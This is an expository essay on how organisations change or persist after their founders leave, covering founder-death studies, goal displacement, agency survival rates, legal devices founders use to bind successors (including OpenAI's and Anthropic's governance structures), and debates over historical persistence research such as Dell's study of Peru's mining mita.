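Founders usually leave for reasons connected with how the firm is doing, but nobody chooses when an unexpected death happens. So researchers can compare start-ups that lost a founder this way with similar ones that didn't, and treat the difference as the effect of the loss.

*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (Kim and Kim, 2024) used US government records to match start-ups whose founders had died prematurely with nearly identical firms in the same region and industry. The sample included thousands of firms, and start-ups were about 50% less likely to change after losing a founder (Knowledge at Wharton, *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*). If 10% of comparable firms made a change, only about 5% of those that had lost a founder would. The changes included moving into a different industry or relocating (Rice Business, *Founder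 Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*).

A firm may keep doing what it did before its founder left because nobody who remains can redirect it, so its continuity is weaker evidence of persistence than it first appears. A founder often has both the authority to order a change and the knowledge to carry it out. Until conditions change, an observer can't tell whether a firm has kept its strategy because the strategy still works or because no one can replace it.

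The results for recessions favour this second explanation. The loss of a founder reduced change most during downturns, when firms presumably had more reason to adapt. Burja's theory predicts this if the successors received the founder's procedures without the founder's skill. The results don't prove that the changes these firms didn't make would have helped them, because moving to a new industry in a recession is risky.

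Losing a founder made less difference when that founder had more experience in the firm's industry. Some founders themselves resist change. Kim and Kim give the example of Tim Westergren of the online radio company Pandora, who for years refused to change its business model as on-demand services such as Spotify grew. He wanted listeners to discover little-known musicians through a curated service.

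The Stanford firms seem to show the opposite pattern, since those with a new chief executive had changed more. This is probably because of how the founders left. A board that replaces a founder often wants a new direction, whereas a death leaves the firm without a plan. The studies also measured different kinds of change, and a firm can rewrite its employment practices without moving to another industry.

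Other studies of deaths show that firms lose more than their ability to change course. Becker and Hvide (2016), in *Do entrepreneurs matter?*, examined the deaths of several hundred entrepreneurs and found large, sustained declines in performance at both mature and very young firms. The deaths of managers who weren't entrepreneurs had smaller effects, so the disruption of replacing a manager can't be the whole explanation.

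The first employees matter too. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied non-founders who joined a start-up in its first year. When one of them died, employment and revenue fell and stayed lower for at least ten years. The death of a later joiner caused only a small, temporary decline. Some of what a firm seems to have learned from its founder may therefore be known only to the founder's first colleagues, and the founder's departure alone won't show whether the firm can do without those colleagues.

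*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that more employees left after a founder died. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. Weber's account would lead us to expect the opposite pattern with age, since followers in older firms have had more time to turn the founder's personal authority into rules. Personal loyalty seems to have kept growing in these firms, whatever rules they had adopted.

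### How Zeiss kept its founders' methods

The German optics firm Carl Zeiss shows how a practice can pass from individuals into an organisation. Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena in 1846 and insisted on extreme precision. He once smashed a worker's microscope stands with a hammer because they fell short of his standard. He also wanted to design lenses by calculation, while other makers relied on trial and error, but the first mathematician he asked for help failed to find a method. The physicist Ernst Abbe joined him in 1866 and had worked out the theory by 1872. Design by calculation took hold a quarter of a century after the founding, so imprinting isn't limited to an organisation's first years.

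Zeiss and Abbe passed on their methods in several ways:

- **Jobs and departments.** Abbe at first did all the calculations and technical drawings himself. As the firm grew, he hired specialists for each task and later gave them their own offices, which his successors kept and expanded.
- **Teaching.** Zeiss trained his apprentices in person. Abbe questioned one future manager, Max Fischer, for two hours a day for two years, until he was satisfied that Fischer would decide as he would.
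- **Example.** Abbe combined research with management, and later directors deliberately did the same.
- **Written rules.** In 1891 Abbe transferred the firm to a foundation. Its statutes had 122 sections. They required a scientist on the board and barred the firm from industries without a close link to science.

Zeiss lost its patent documents, technical drawings and many employees as a result of the Second World War. In 1945 American troops took 77 of its most important staff west before Soviet forces occupied Jena, and two Zeiss firms emerged, one in each part of Germany. Managers in both firms set up calculation and development offices again, although Abbe had died 40 years earlier.

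East Germany nationalised its Zeiss firm in 1948 and suspended the statutes. The management scholars Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander found that, four decades after the split, the fields in which the East and West German firms patented still had a correlation of 0.93. The statutes alone can't explain this, because they no longer applied in the East. Shared training and habits are a likely explanation, but two makers of precision optics might have worked in similar fields whatever their history. Zeiss is also an extreme case, so it shows how a founder's methods can survive but not how often they do.

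People can also preserve a founder's ideas by changing how they use them. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, observed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Its members kept the founders' imprint alive while the new leaders reworked it. De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a "sedimented imprint", in which later layers build on the first. The original imprint lasted, but its function and how it was expressed changed.

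### When does behaviour depend on one person?

Evidence from the deaths of national leaders suggests that rules can limit how much depends on one person. In "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents after the Second World War. A death might slow economic growth or speed it up, depending on how good the leader was, and these effects could cancel out in an average. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by an unusual amount in either direction.

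"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that economic growth changed after national leaders died in office, mainly in autocracies. It estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. It found no clear effect in democracies. This fits Weber's distinction between personal authority and the authority of an office, because a democratic leader's successor inherits a post with defined powers and limits. Democracies also differ from autocracies in other ways, such as wealth, so the comparison doesn't show that the limits alone made the difference.

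Scientific fields can depend on prominent individuals even though no one person runs them. In "Superstar Extinction" (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The co-authors still had their jobs and laboratories, but no institution replaced the ideas they used to get from the scientist who died.

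A later study by Azoulay and other colleagues, "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), followed the fields of 452 such scientists. Collaborators published less in a field after its star died, but publications by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8%. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership.

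The deaths of their leaders therefore made start-ups less likely to change but opened scientific fields to new directions. This may be because researchers can enter a field without permission from the people who led it, whereas nobody can redirect a start-up without first gaining control of it.

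## Does an organisation that survives keep its purpose?

An organisation's purpose can change even if no successor intends it. Sociologists call it goal displacement when another aim, often to survive or to follow its own procedures, replaces an organisation's stated purpose.

The sociologist Robert Michels saw the German Social Democratic Party, which he belonged to in the early 1900s, putting its own survival ahead of its original purpose. In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels accepts that workers have to organise and calls organisation "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong". But a large party hires full-time officials and starts newspapers and training schools. Its leaders then have patronage because they decide who gets the paid jobs, as New World Encyclopedia's *Robert Michels* explains. A metalworker who becomes a party editor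 has a salary to lose if the police close the party down. Michels expected such officials to grow cautious, so that a revolutionary party would end up protecting its own offices and funds. Each new official inherits the same salary and reason for caution, so the party can keep putting its survival first after the original officials leave.

Michels thought that a few leaders would come to dominate every large organisation, and called this an "iron law". In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset and colleagues described an exception, an American printers' union in which two parties regularly competed for office. Printing was a well-paid and respected trade, so a defeated leader could return to it without losing much. The case counts against the law but supports Michels's explanation for it, since the union's officials had less reason to cling to their posts.

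In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton traced another kind of displacement to the way bureaucracies train and reward staff. He argued that officials who earn promotions and pensions by following rules come to value the rules for their own sake. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because applicants had to live in the United States for five continuous years, and he had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

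An organisation may also give up part of its purpose to win support. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. The TVA ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an association of better-off farmers. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing potential opponents into an organisation's decision-making so that they won't threaten it. The colleges and their allies then shaped policy. The programme did little for tenant farmers and Black farmers, and the TVA stopped trying to keep a wide belt of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

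The bargain probably helped protect the electricity programme, so the TVA's leaders may have sacrificed one aim to save another. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the same history, emphasises open conflict and "ruthless domination" more than quiet absorption.

### A charity that outlived its task

Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to send dimes to the White House, according to the history on the charity's website. The money helped pay for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the United States licensed in 1955. Vigue (2022), in *March of Dimes begins*, reports that the foundation turned to birth defects, premature births and infant mortality in 1958. It took its present name, the March of Dimes, in 1979.

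Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* raises the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion when their job is done. The sociologist David Sills studied the March of Dimes volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), before the foundation announced its new goals. He expected the foundation to find new goals, because many volunteers already valued it for more than its work on polio.

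A sceptic could see this as an example of Michels's theory. The foundation had staff, local chapters and a famous fundraising campaign, all of which needed a new cause. Its first list of possible causes was long, and included arthritis, viruses and disorders of the nervous system as well as birth defects, which suggests its leaders were looking for a use for the organisation.

But reusing it was also sensible. A new charity for birth defects would have needed years to recruit the volunteers and donors that the foundation already had. The foundation announced the change openly, so anyone who cared only about polio could stop giving. It also continued some of its polio work, since survivors still needed care and unvaccinated people were still catching the disease. Unlike Michels's cautious officials, its leaders took up another goal only after largely achieving the first. The foundation's narrow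 purpose ended, but it kept a broader one, protecting children's health. Its staff were badly placed to judge whether the same donations would have done more good elsewhere.

### How often do organisations survive?

Organisations that lasted long enough to change their purpose are easier to remember than those that closed. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common belief that government agencies rarely close. He found that 27 of the 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, or about 15%, had gone by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding that 251 of 426 agencies created after 1945 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59%, although the article prints 62%.

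The results differ mainly because the studies chose their agencies differently. Suppose a government creates ten agencies every year, and five last two years while the other five last a hundred. After a century, it will have ten short-lived agencies and 500 long-lived ones. A researcher who follows only the agencies that exist then will conclude that nearly all agencies last, although half of those created close within two years. Kaufman's list had this problem because it left out any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. It also covered only cabinet departments, and many of its agencies carried out core functions of the state. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes that Kaufman himself admitted a heavy bias towards continuity.

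Lewis and Kaufman also defined an agency's death differently. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues explain in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* that Kaufman counted a death only when the boundary around the group had disappeared. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but part of its practice survived because a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions.

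Sampling can also make organisations look less durable than they are. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared from the data within roughly ten years of entering it, and the risk of disappearing was much the same at every age. When the researchers left out companies that were still alive in 2009, the estimated time for half to disappear fell to seven years, because this removed the longest-lived firms. Most of the disappearances weren't business failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%.

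Written constitutions don't last long either. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 of them since 1789 and estimated that half end by age 18 and 19% reach 50. An early draft by Elkins and colleagues (2006) gave a median of eight years, probably because it didn't allow for how much longer the constitutions still in force would last.

The table converts each study's results into an average yearly rate. It also includes 63 organisations that the US government created between 1933 and 1936 under Roosevelt's New Deal. Boin and colleagues found that 16 of them still existed in 2007.

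| Population | What counts as an end | Average share ending each year |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies that existed in 1923 (Kaufman) | The group's boundary disappears | 0.3% |
| US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 (Lewis) | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function | 3.8% |
| New Deal organisations (Boin and colleagues) | Abolition, merger or split | 2.5% |
| Listed North American companies (Daepp and colleagues) | The company stops reporting sales as a listed firm | 5.6% |
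| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | Replacement or suspension | 3.8% |

None of these figures measures whether an organisation kept its purpose. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, point out that the TVA began by dealing with floods, soil erosion and hydroelectric power and was running nuclear power stations fifty years later. The New York Port Authority grew out of a dispute over railway freight rates and went on to build bridges, tunnels and airports. Some researchers would count each as a single surviving organisation, while others would divide its history into several. A constitution can also outlast its original purpose. General Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution to entrench authoritarian rule, but Elkins and colleagues note that it remained in force, with significant amendments, after the country became a democracy.

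Survival is also weak evidence that an organisation serves its purpose well. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, but poor performance against targets didn't raise an agency's risk of closure. Changing course may not help an agency survive either. In a study of 142 independent US agencies, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that fundamental adaptation made no significant difference to survival.

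### Can founders bind their successors?

Founders who expect opponents to take over can try to protect their work by law. Political scientists call this "hardwiring" when politicians do it to an agency. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, because closing them takes an act of Congress. The risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency begins.

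The party that creates an organisation may also close it. Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress when the New Deal organisations were created, and also when 83% of the later closures took place. More than half of the organisations closed within 12 years, before any Republican president or Congress could have abolished them. Some were always meant to be temporary, but others lost the Democrats' support.

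**Entrenched clauses.** Drafters may make parts of a constitution hard or impossible to amend. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, for instance, forbids any amendment that would abolish the federal system or the protection of human dignity. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 banned all amendments for ten years, but the country replaced it in 1831. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, since a leader who can't change the rules may replace the whole constitution.

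Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014. The Local reports that Tom Ginsburg and James Melton attribute its survival to flexibility. Even so, Norwegian politicians can't vote on a proposed amendment until after the next general election. A constitution that survives because people keep changing it may also lose whatever its founders most wanted to protect.

Some people think founders shouldn't bind their successors for long. Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years. The *Conclusion* to Elkins and colleagues' later book notes that 19 years is also the predicted life expectancy of constitutions.

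**Trusts.** A donor can give money to trustees, who must then use it for the purpose the donor chose. A charitable trust can last indefinitely, but courts may change its purpose if it becomes impossible to carry out, under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and some of his relatives claimed the money. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected their claim and directed the money to the education of freed slaves.

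Jackson's friends had disagreed about what he would have wanted. The trustee Wendell Phillips hoped to campaign for Black men's right to vote, while another, William Lloyd Garrison, favoured schools. The trust kept the money for purposes close to Jackson's cause, but he hadn't foreseen this choice, so his instructions couldn't settle it.

**Foundation charters.** Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter allowed it to spend money on scientific, educational and charitable purposes, "all for the public welfare". After Edsel and Henry died in the 1940s, the foundation inherited most of the Ford Motor Company's shares and became the largest in the world. The trustees commissioned a study of what to do with the money, and expanded the foundation from a mainly local charity into one that worked on democracy, education and poverty around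 the world.

Edsel's son Henry Ford II resigned from the board in 1976. In his letter, he described the foundation as "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its work hardly acknowledged this. He had no legal case, because the trustees had done nothing the charter forbade. The charter's broad wording let the foundation adapt without going to court, but it also gave the family no way to enforce its own idea of the public welfare. Yet even detailed statutes like those at Zeiss can't bind a government willing to suspend them.

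### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

Leading AI companies have stated purposes nearly as broad as the Ford Foundation's. OpenAI declares in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", as quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a critical report for the AI Now Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to use legal structures to protect their missions from commercial pressure. Co-founders still ran both companies during the changes described here, so these cases test the structures against the need for money and competition, but not against leadership turnover.

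OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that intended to publish its findings. Four years later it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, says that Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a share of profits, capped at 100 times its investment. Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board, which had the final say over the business.

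The board used that power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him to be candid. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. Many employees owned stakes they hoped to sell, which fits Michels's account, though they may also have thought the board had treated Altman unfairly.

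In late 2024 investors put pressure on OpenAI's structure by providing $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company within two years. That December OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* quotes the company's explanation that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined" and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Former employees, labour groups and Elon Musk objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

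In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. It can still pay profits to shareholders (Engadget, *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*), and investors' returns are no longer capped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company, and Microsoft owns about 27%.

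OpenAI says its restructuring strengthened its mission. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, who wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now has "a direct path to major resources". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists concessions the state won, including commitments to use charitable assets for their intended purpose and to prioritise safety.

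The legal design addresses an earlier criticism. The law professor Michael Dorff had warned that a nonprofit with ordinary shares could lose control as the company issued new ones, and suggested giving it a special class of shares with the right to elect most of the directors. OpenAI did something similar with its "Class N" stock, which Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, reports lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake. Bracy, a critic of the restructuring, wants the US financial regulator to examine the arrangement.

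A more serious weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors were also directors of the company. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline set in OpenAI's agreement with California. The nine shared directors owe duties to both bodies and would have to overrule themselves if the mission and the business conflicted. OpenAI could reply that directors who know the company well are better able to direct it, but they are also more likely to share its management's view of what the mission requires.

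Critics also point to the mission statement on OpenAI's tax forms. In the 2023 version, the company aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next version left out "safely". A change in wording is weaker evidence than a change in conduct, and California's conditions on safety apply regardless of the wording on the tax form. But those conditions depend on officials being willing to enforce them. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its record on user safety, data and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

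### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its legal purpose, which Lévesque quotes from the company's certificates of incorporation, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. This arrangement separates the trustees from the business more clearly than OpenAI's overlapping boards do.

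When Anthropic announced the trust, however, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trustees gained power. It called the arrangement an experiment that might need correcting. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who writes on AI safety, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless in practice, because outsiders didn't know how large a majority could override it.

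In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also made the more specific promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to delay development if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

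Critics replied that a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing hard, which is when Anthropic gave it up. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument describes a real problem, which a fish farmer also faces when he pays for a filter and the other farmers on the lake do not. The original promise was not self-enforcing, because a pause would have harmed the company whether or not its rivals joined in. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a company that drops a promise once the harm to its business becomes clear makes its remaining promises less credible.

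Neither the trust nor the company's legal purpose prevented the change. Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause and still say it was developing AI responsibly, because its stated purpose doesn't specify when to stop. The commitment was part of a company policy, which the board could amend after consulting the trust. If the founders had put it in the certificate of incorporation, removing it would have required a stockholder vote.

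## How long do the effects of past institutions last?

An institution can affect people long after a government abolishes it. In 1812, Spain ended the *mita*, which had forced Andean men to work in mines for nearly 240 years. In 2001, households in the districts that had supplied the workers still seemed poorer than those in nearby districts that had not.

Researchers call the lasting effects of past institutions historical persistence. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a blog post on a review of the field, defines it as "causal effects" that last a decade or more and explain differences between places. That definition includes the effects of institutions that no longer exist, so evidence of persistence isn't always evidence that an institution has survived.

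Researchers usually check whether some past feature of many places predicts something about the same places today. But rulers seldom choose at random where to impose an institution. If Spain had taken its mita workers from the poorest villages, those villages might be poor now for reasons that predate the mita.

Comparing places on either side of an old border can reduce this problem. Villages a few kilometres apart usually have similar soil and weather. If one ruler treated them differently and later rulers treated them alike, a sudden difference at the old border probably comes from the earlier treatment.

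Comparing people on either side of a former border shows the effect of past institutions only if the two sides were alike before the border existed. Germans who grew up under communism are more likely than other Germans to favour state support, but communism may not explain the whole difference. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, a survey of the field, notes that the area that became East Germany already had lower church attendance, more working women and more Communist voters before 1945.

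### Peru's mining draft

*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) is the best-known border study. From 1573, the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. A community that sent too few had to pay for hired workers. Communities outside the boundary were exempt.

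Officials chose districts close to the mines and high in the mountains, because they believed only highlanders could survive the work. Much of the boundary therefore follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and ethnic make-up change abruptly. Dell used only the stretch that crosses the mountains in southern Peru, where altitude is similar on both sides. She also left out the city of Cusco, because most of it lay outside the mita area and it may owe some of its wealth to having been the Inca capital.

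Dell used records from 1572 to check whether the two sides had started out alike. Spanish inspectors had just set each district's taxes according to what they thought people could pay. She found no significant difference across this stretch of the boundary in tax per man or in the proportions of men, women and boys.

She then used a method called regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump at a boundary. A simplified version of her equation is

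log(consumption) = *f*(location) + *γM* + other factors

Here *M* is 1 for a household in a former mita district and 0 for any other. The function *f* allows for gradual change across the map, such as incomes that rise towards a city, and *γ* is the jump at the boundary. One of Dell's estimates of *γ* is −0.284, which means households inside the boundary consume about 25% less than those outside it.

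The result depends partly on the choice of *f*. Dell used three versions, based on latitude and longitude, distance from Potosí, and distance from the boundary. Among households within 100 km of the boundary, estimated consumption was between 24% and 29% lower in the former mita districts, depending on the version. The version with latitude and longitude can follow the most complicated patterns, but its estimate is the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% lower to 11% higher. The household survey covered only about a quarter of the districts, which makes precise estimates difficult.

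Dell had better data on children's heights, from a 2005 census of about 159,000 schoolchildren in 289 districts. Stunted growth, which is related to malnutrition, affected about 40% of children in the region. It was about 6 percentage points more common in former mita districts, and Dell found a difference in nearly all the main versions of her analysis.

### From forced labour to missing roads

Dell's explanation begins with land. A *hacienda* was a rural estate with its own resident workers, and its owner did not want to lose them to the mines for a year. Spain therefore restricted haciendas inside the mita area. In 1689, mita districts had one hacienda on average, and Dell estimates that they would have had about 11 more without the mita. By 1940 the gap was smaller but still there.

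Roads are the next link, because established landowners had secure property and political connections and lobbied successfully for them. Former mita districts now have about 20 metres of regional road per square kilometre, and Dell estimates that the mita reduced this by 29 to 36 metres. Farmers there are also less likely to sell any of their produce. Schooling seems to matter less, since she found some evidence of a gap in 1876 and 1940 but little today.

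Peru broke up the haciendas after a land reform in 1969. By the 2001 survey, both the mita and the estates were gone, but small farmers outside the old boundary could still use the landowners' roads.

Some of the damage inside the boundary came after the mita ended. Spain had protected communal land there so that villages could support the men they sent to the mines. Peru abolished communal ownership in 1821 without giving peasants titles they could enforce. Landowners then seized land, and rebellions and banditry followed. This looks more like one of Mahoney's reactive sequences, in which each event provokes the next, than like an institution that reproduces itself.

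Dell presents the chain from land to roads as a hypothesis. Her data show that the boundary predicts each link, but not that one link caused the next. Migration may also have played a part. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47% fewer surnames in former mita districts, which suggests that few outsiders settled there. Many people had fled the mita while it lasted. If they were healthier or more skilled than those who stayed, their departure may account for part of today's gap.

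### Trust, distrust and cheating

Beliefs, like poverty, may persist. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) combined modern surveys with records of how many people each ethnic group lost to the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades. At first, African states captured most slaves in raids and wars. Later, people also kidnapped or tricked their neighbours, and even friends and relatives, and sold them. Nunn and Wantchekon found that people from the groups that lost the most members are less trusting today.

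Groups that were already distrustful might have lost more people to the slave trade because they were divided. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore predicted each group's losses from how far each person's ancestors had lived from the coast, while allowing for where that person lives now. They also studied people who had moved away from their ancestors' homes, and concluded that most of the effect comes from beliefs and norms that people carry with them. As Voth points out, studying movers rules out much of the influence of poverty where people live now, but movers may have formed their attitudes in childhood, before they left.

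In "The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!" (2016), Sascha Becker and colleagues studied trust in officials, a belief with a more benign origin. The Habsburg Empire, which had a reputation for well-run local administration, collapsed in 1918. Its old border now runs through several countries, so within each country people on both sides live under the same national laws. Those on the former Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and paid fewer bribes to them. The researchers found no such difference across false borders they drew elsewhere. Trust in other people did not differ in the same way, so Habsburg rule seems to have affected views of officials in particular.

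A strong state can also have the opposite effect. From the seventeenth century, the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had courts with juries, a police force and taxes. In "The Evolution of Culture and Institutions" (2017), Sara Lowes and colleagues compared descendants of its subjects with people whose ancestors had lived just outside it. Participants played dice games in which they could cheat for money unseen. The researchers estimated cheating in each group from how the dice should fall on average, and found that the descendants of the kingdom's subjects cheated more.

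Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to follow rules when the state enforces them. If so, the Kuba state partly undermined itself by weakening a norm that helped it govern. Voth is more cautious because the participants lived in the city of Kananga, and migrants may differ from people who stayed behind. Other research on Africa links centralised precolonial states with better development today, so the Kuba result may not apply widely.

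### Can spatial noise pass for history?

All these studies compare places, and nearby places tend to be alike. The economist Morgan Kelly argued that this similarity can make unrelated facts look connected.

Suppose a country has four valleys with 25 villages in each, and all the villages are rich in two valleys and poor in the other two. Centuries ago, each valley's bishop tossed a coin to decide whether to hold heresy trials. In one of the 16 ways the four coins can fall, both rich valleys have trials and neither poor one does, and in another the reverse happens. The trials therefore have a one in eight chance of seeming to explain the wealth of all 100 villages, although they had no effect on it. A researcher who counts the villages as 100 separate cases, when there are really only four, would think such a match almost impossible by chance.

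*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) uses computer simulations to show how often a standard statistical test can find a relationship between unrelated patterns on a map. Kelly generated pairs of unrelated patterns in which nearby points had similar values, known as spatial noise, and tested whether one pattern predicted the other at 200 random points. The test should find a false relationship about 5% of the time, but it found one nearly half the time when the similarity between points faded out over 30% of the map's width.

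Comparing places on either side of a border doesn't remove the problem. Kelly replaced household consumption in the Peruvian towns with spatial noise of the same range. In half of his tests, the difference across the mita boundary was still more than 7.5 times its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. Researchers normally count anything above about twice the standard error as significant.

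Kelly then checked 27 persistence studies from leading journals and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust. He tested one result from each study, usually a version with few or no control variables, and stressed that he wasn't trying to disprove any of the studies. In *Understanding Persistence*, a follow-up on 25 studies, he found that allowing for gradual trends across the map typically cut an effect by more than half.

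In a survey, Voth questions these critiques and concludes that persistence is real, but accepts that researchers often misattribute causes or search through data until something looks significant. He places more trust in studies that measure the same trait in the past and the present, or that follow people who have moved. Studying movers helps to separate people's beliefs from their surroundings, but it doesn't fully answer Kelly's critique, because groups whose ancestors were neighbours may still resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the slave trade.

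Conley and Kelly went further in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), which the *Journal of International Economics* published in 2025. They allowed for gradual trends and then grouped the places in each study into a few large clusters, usually four, much like the valleys in the example. Of 30 results, two remained significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. If the mita had no effect, there would be a 19% chance of finding a difference in consumption at least as large as Dell's. For Nunn and Wantchekon's result on trust, the figure is 58%. Conley and Kelly didn't test Dell's result on stunted growth or the Habsburg and Kuba research.

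They acknowledge that failing this test doesn't prove an effect is absent. With four clusters, an estimate must exceed 3.2 times its standard error to be significant, so the test will miss many real effects. Dell's consumption result is therefore uncertain, but not refuted. Her 1572 records still make it less likely that the poverty predates the mita, though they can't rule out a later misfortune that happened to fall mostly on one side of the mita boundary.

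The two camps have since moved closer on method. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, published software that detects and corrects for an extreme form of similarity between neighbouring places. An online digest of the research behind it, *Mueller and Watson (Econometrica, 2024)* (2024), compares the problem to data that drift over time, where economists study year-to-year changes instead of levels. Voth defended persistence research in 2020, and his work on these tools suggests that its supporters now also see spatial noise as something to test for.

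### Surviving institutions and surviving consequences

Even if all four main findings are correct, they are about different kinds of survival. Dell's study shows that a consequence of the mita has survived. Nobody in Peru follows the mita's rules any more, but a district can still lack roads because of it, even if everyone there has forgotten why.

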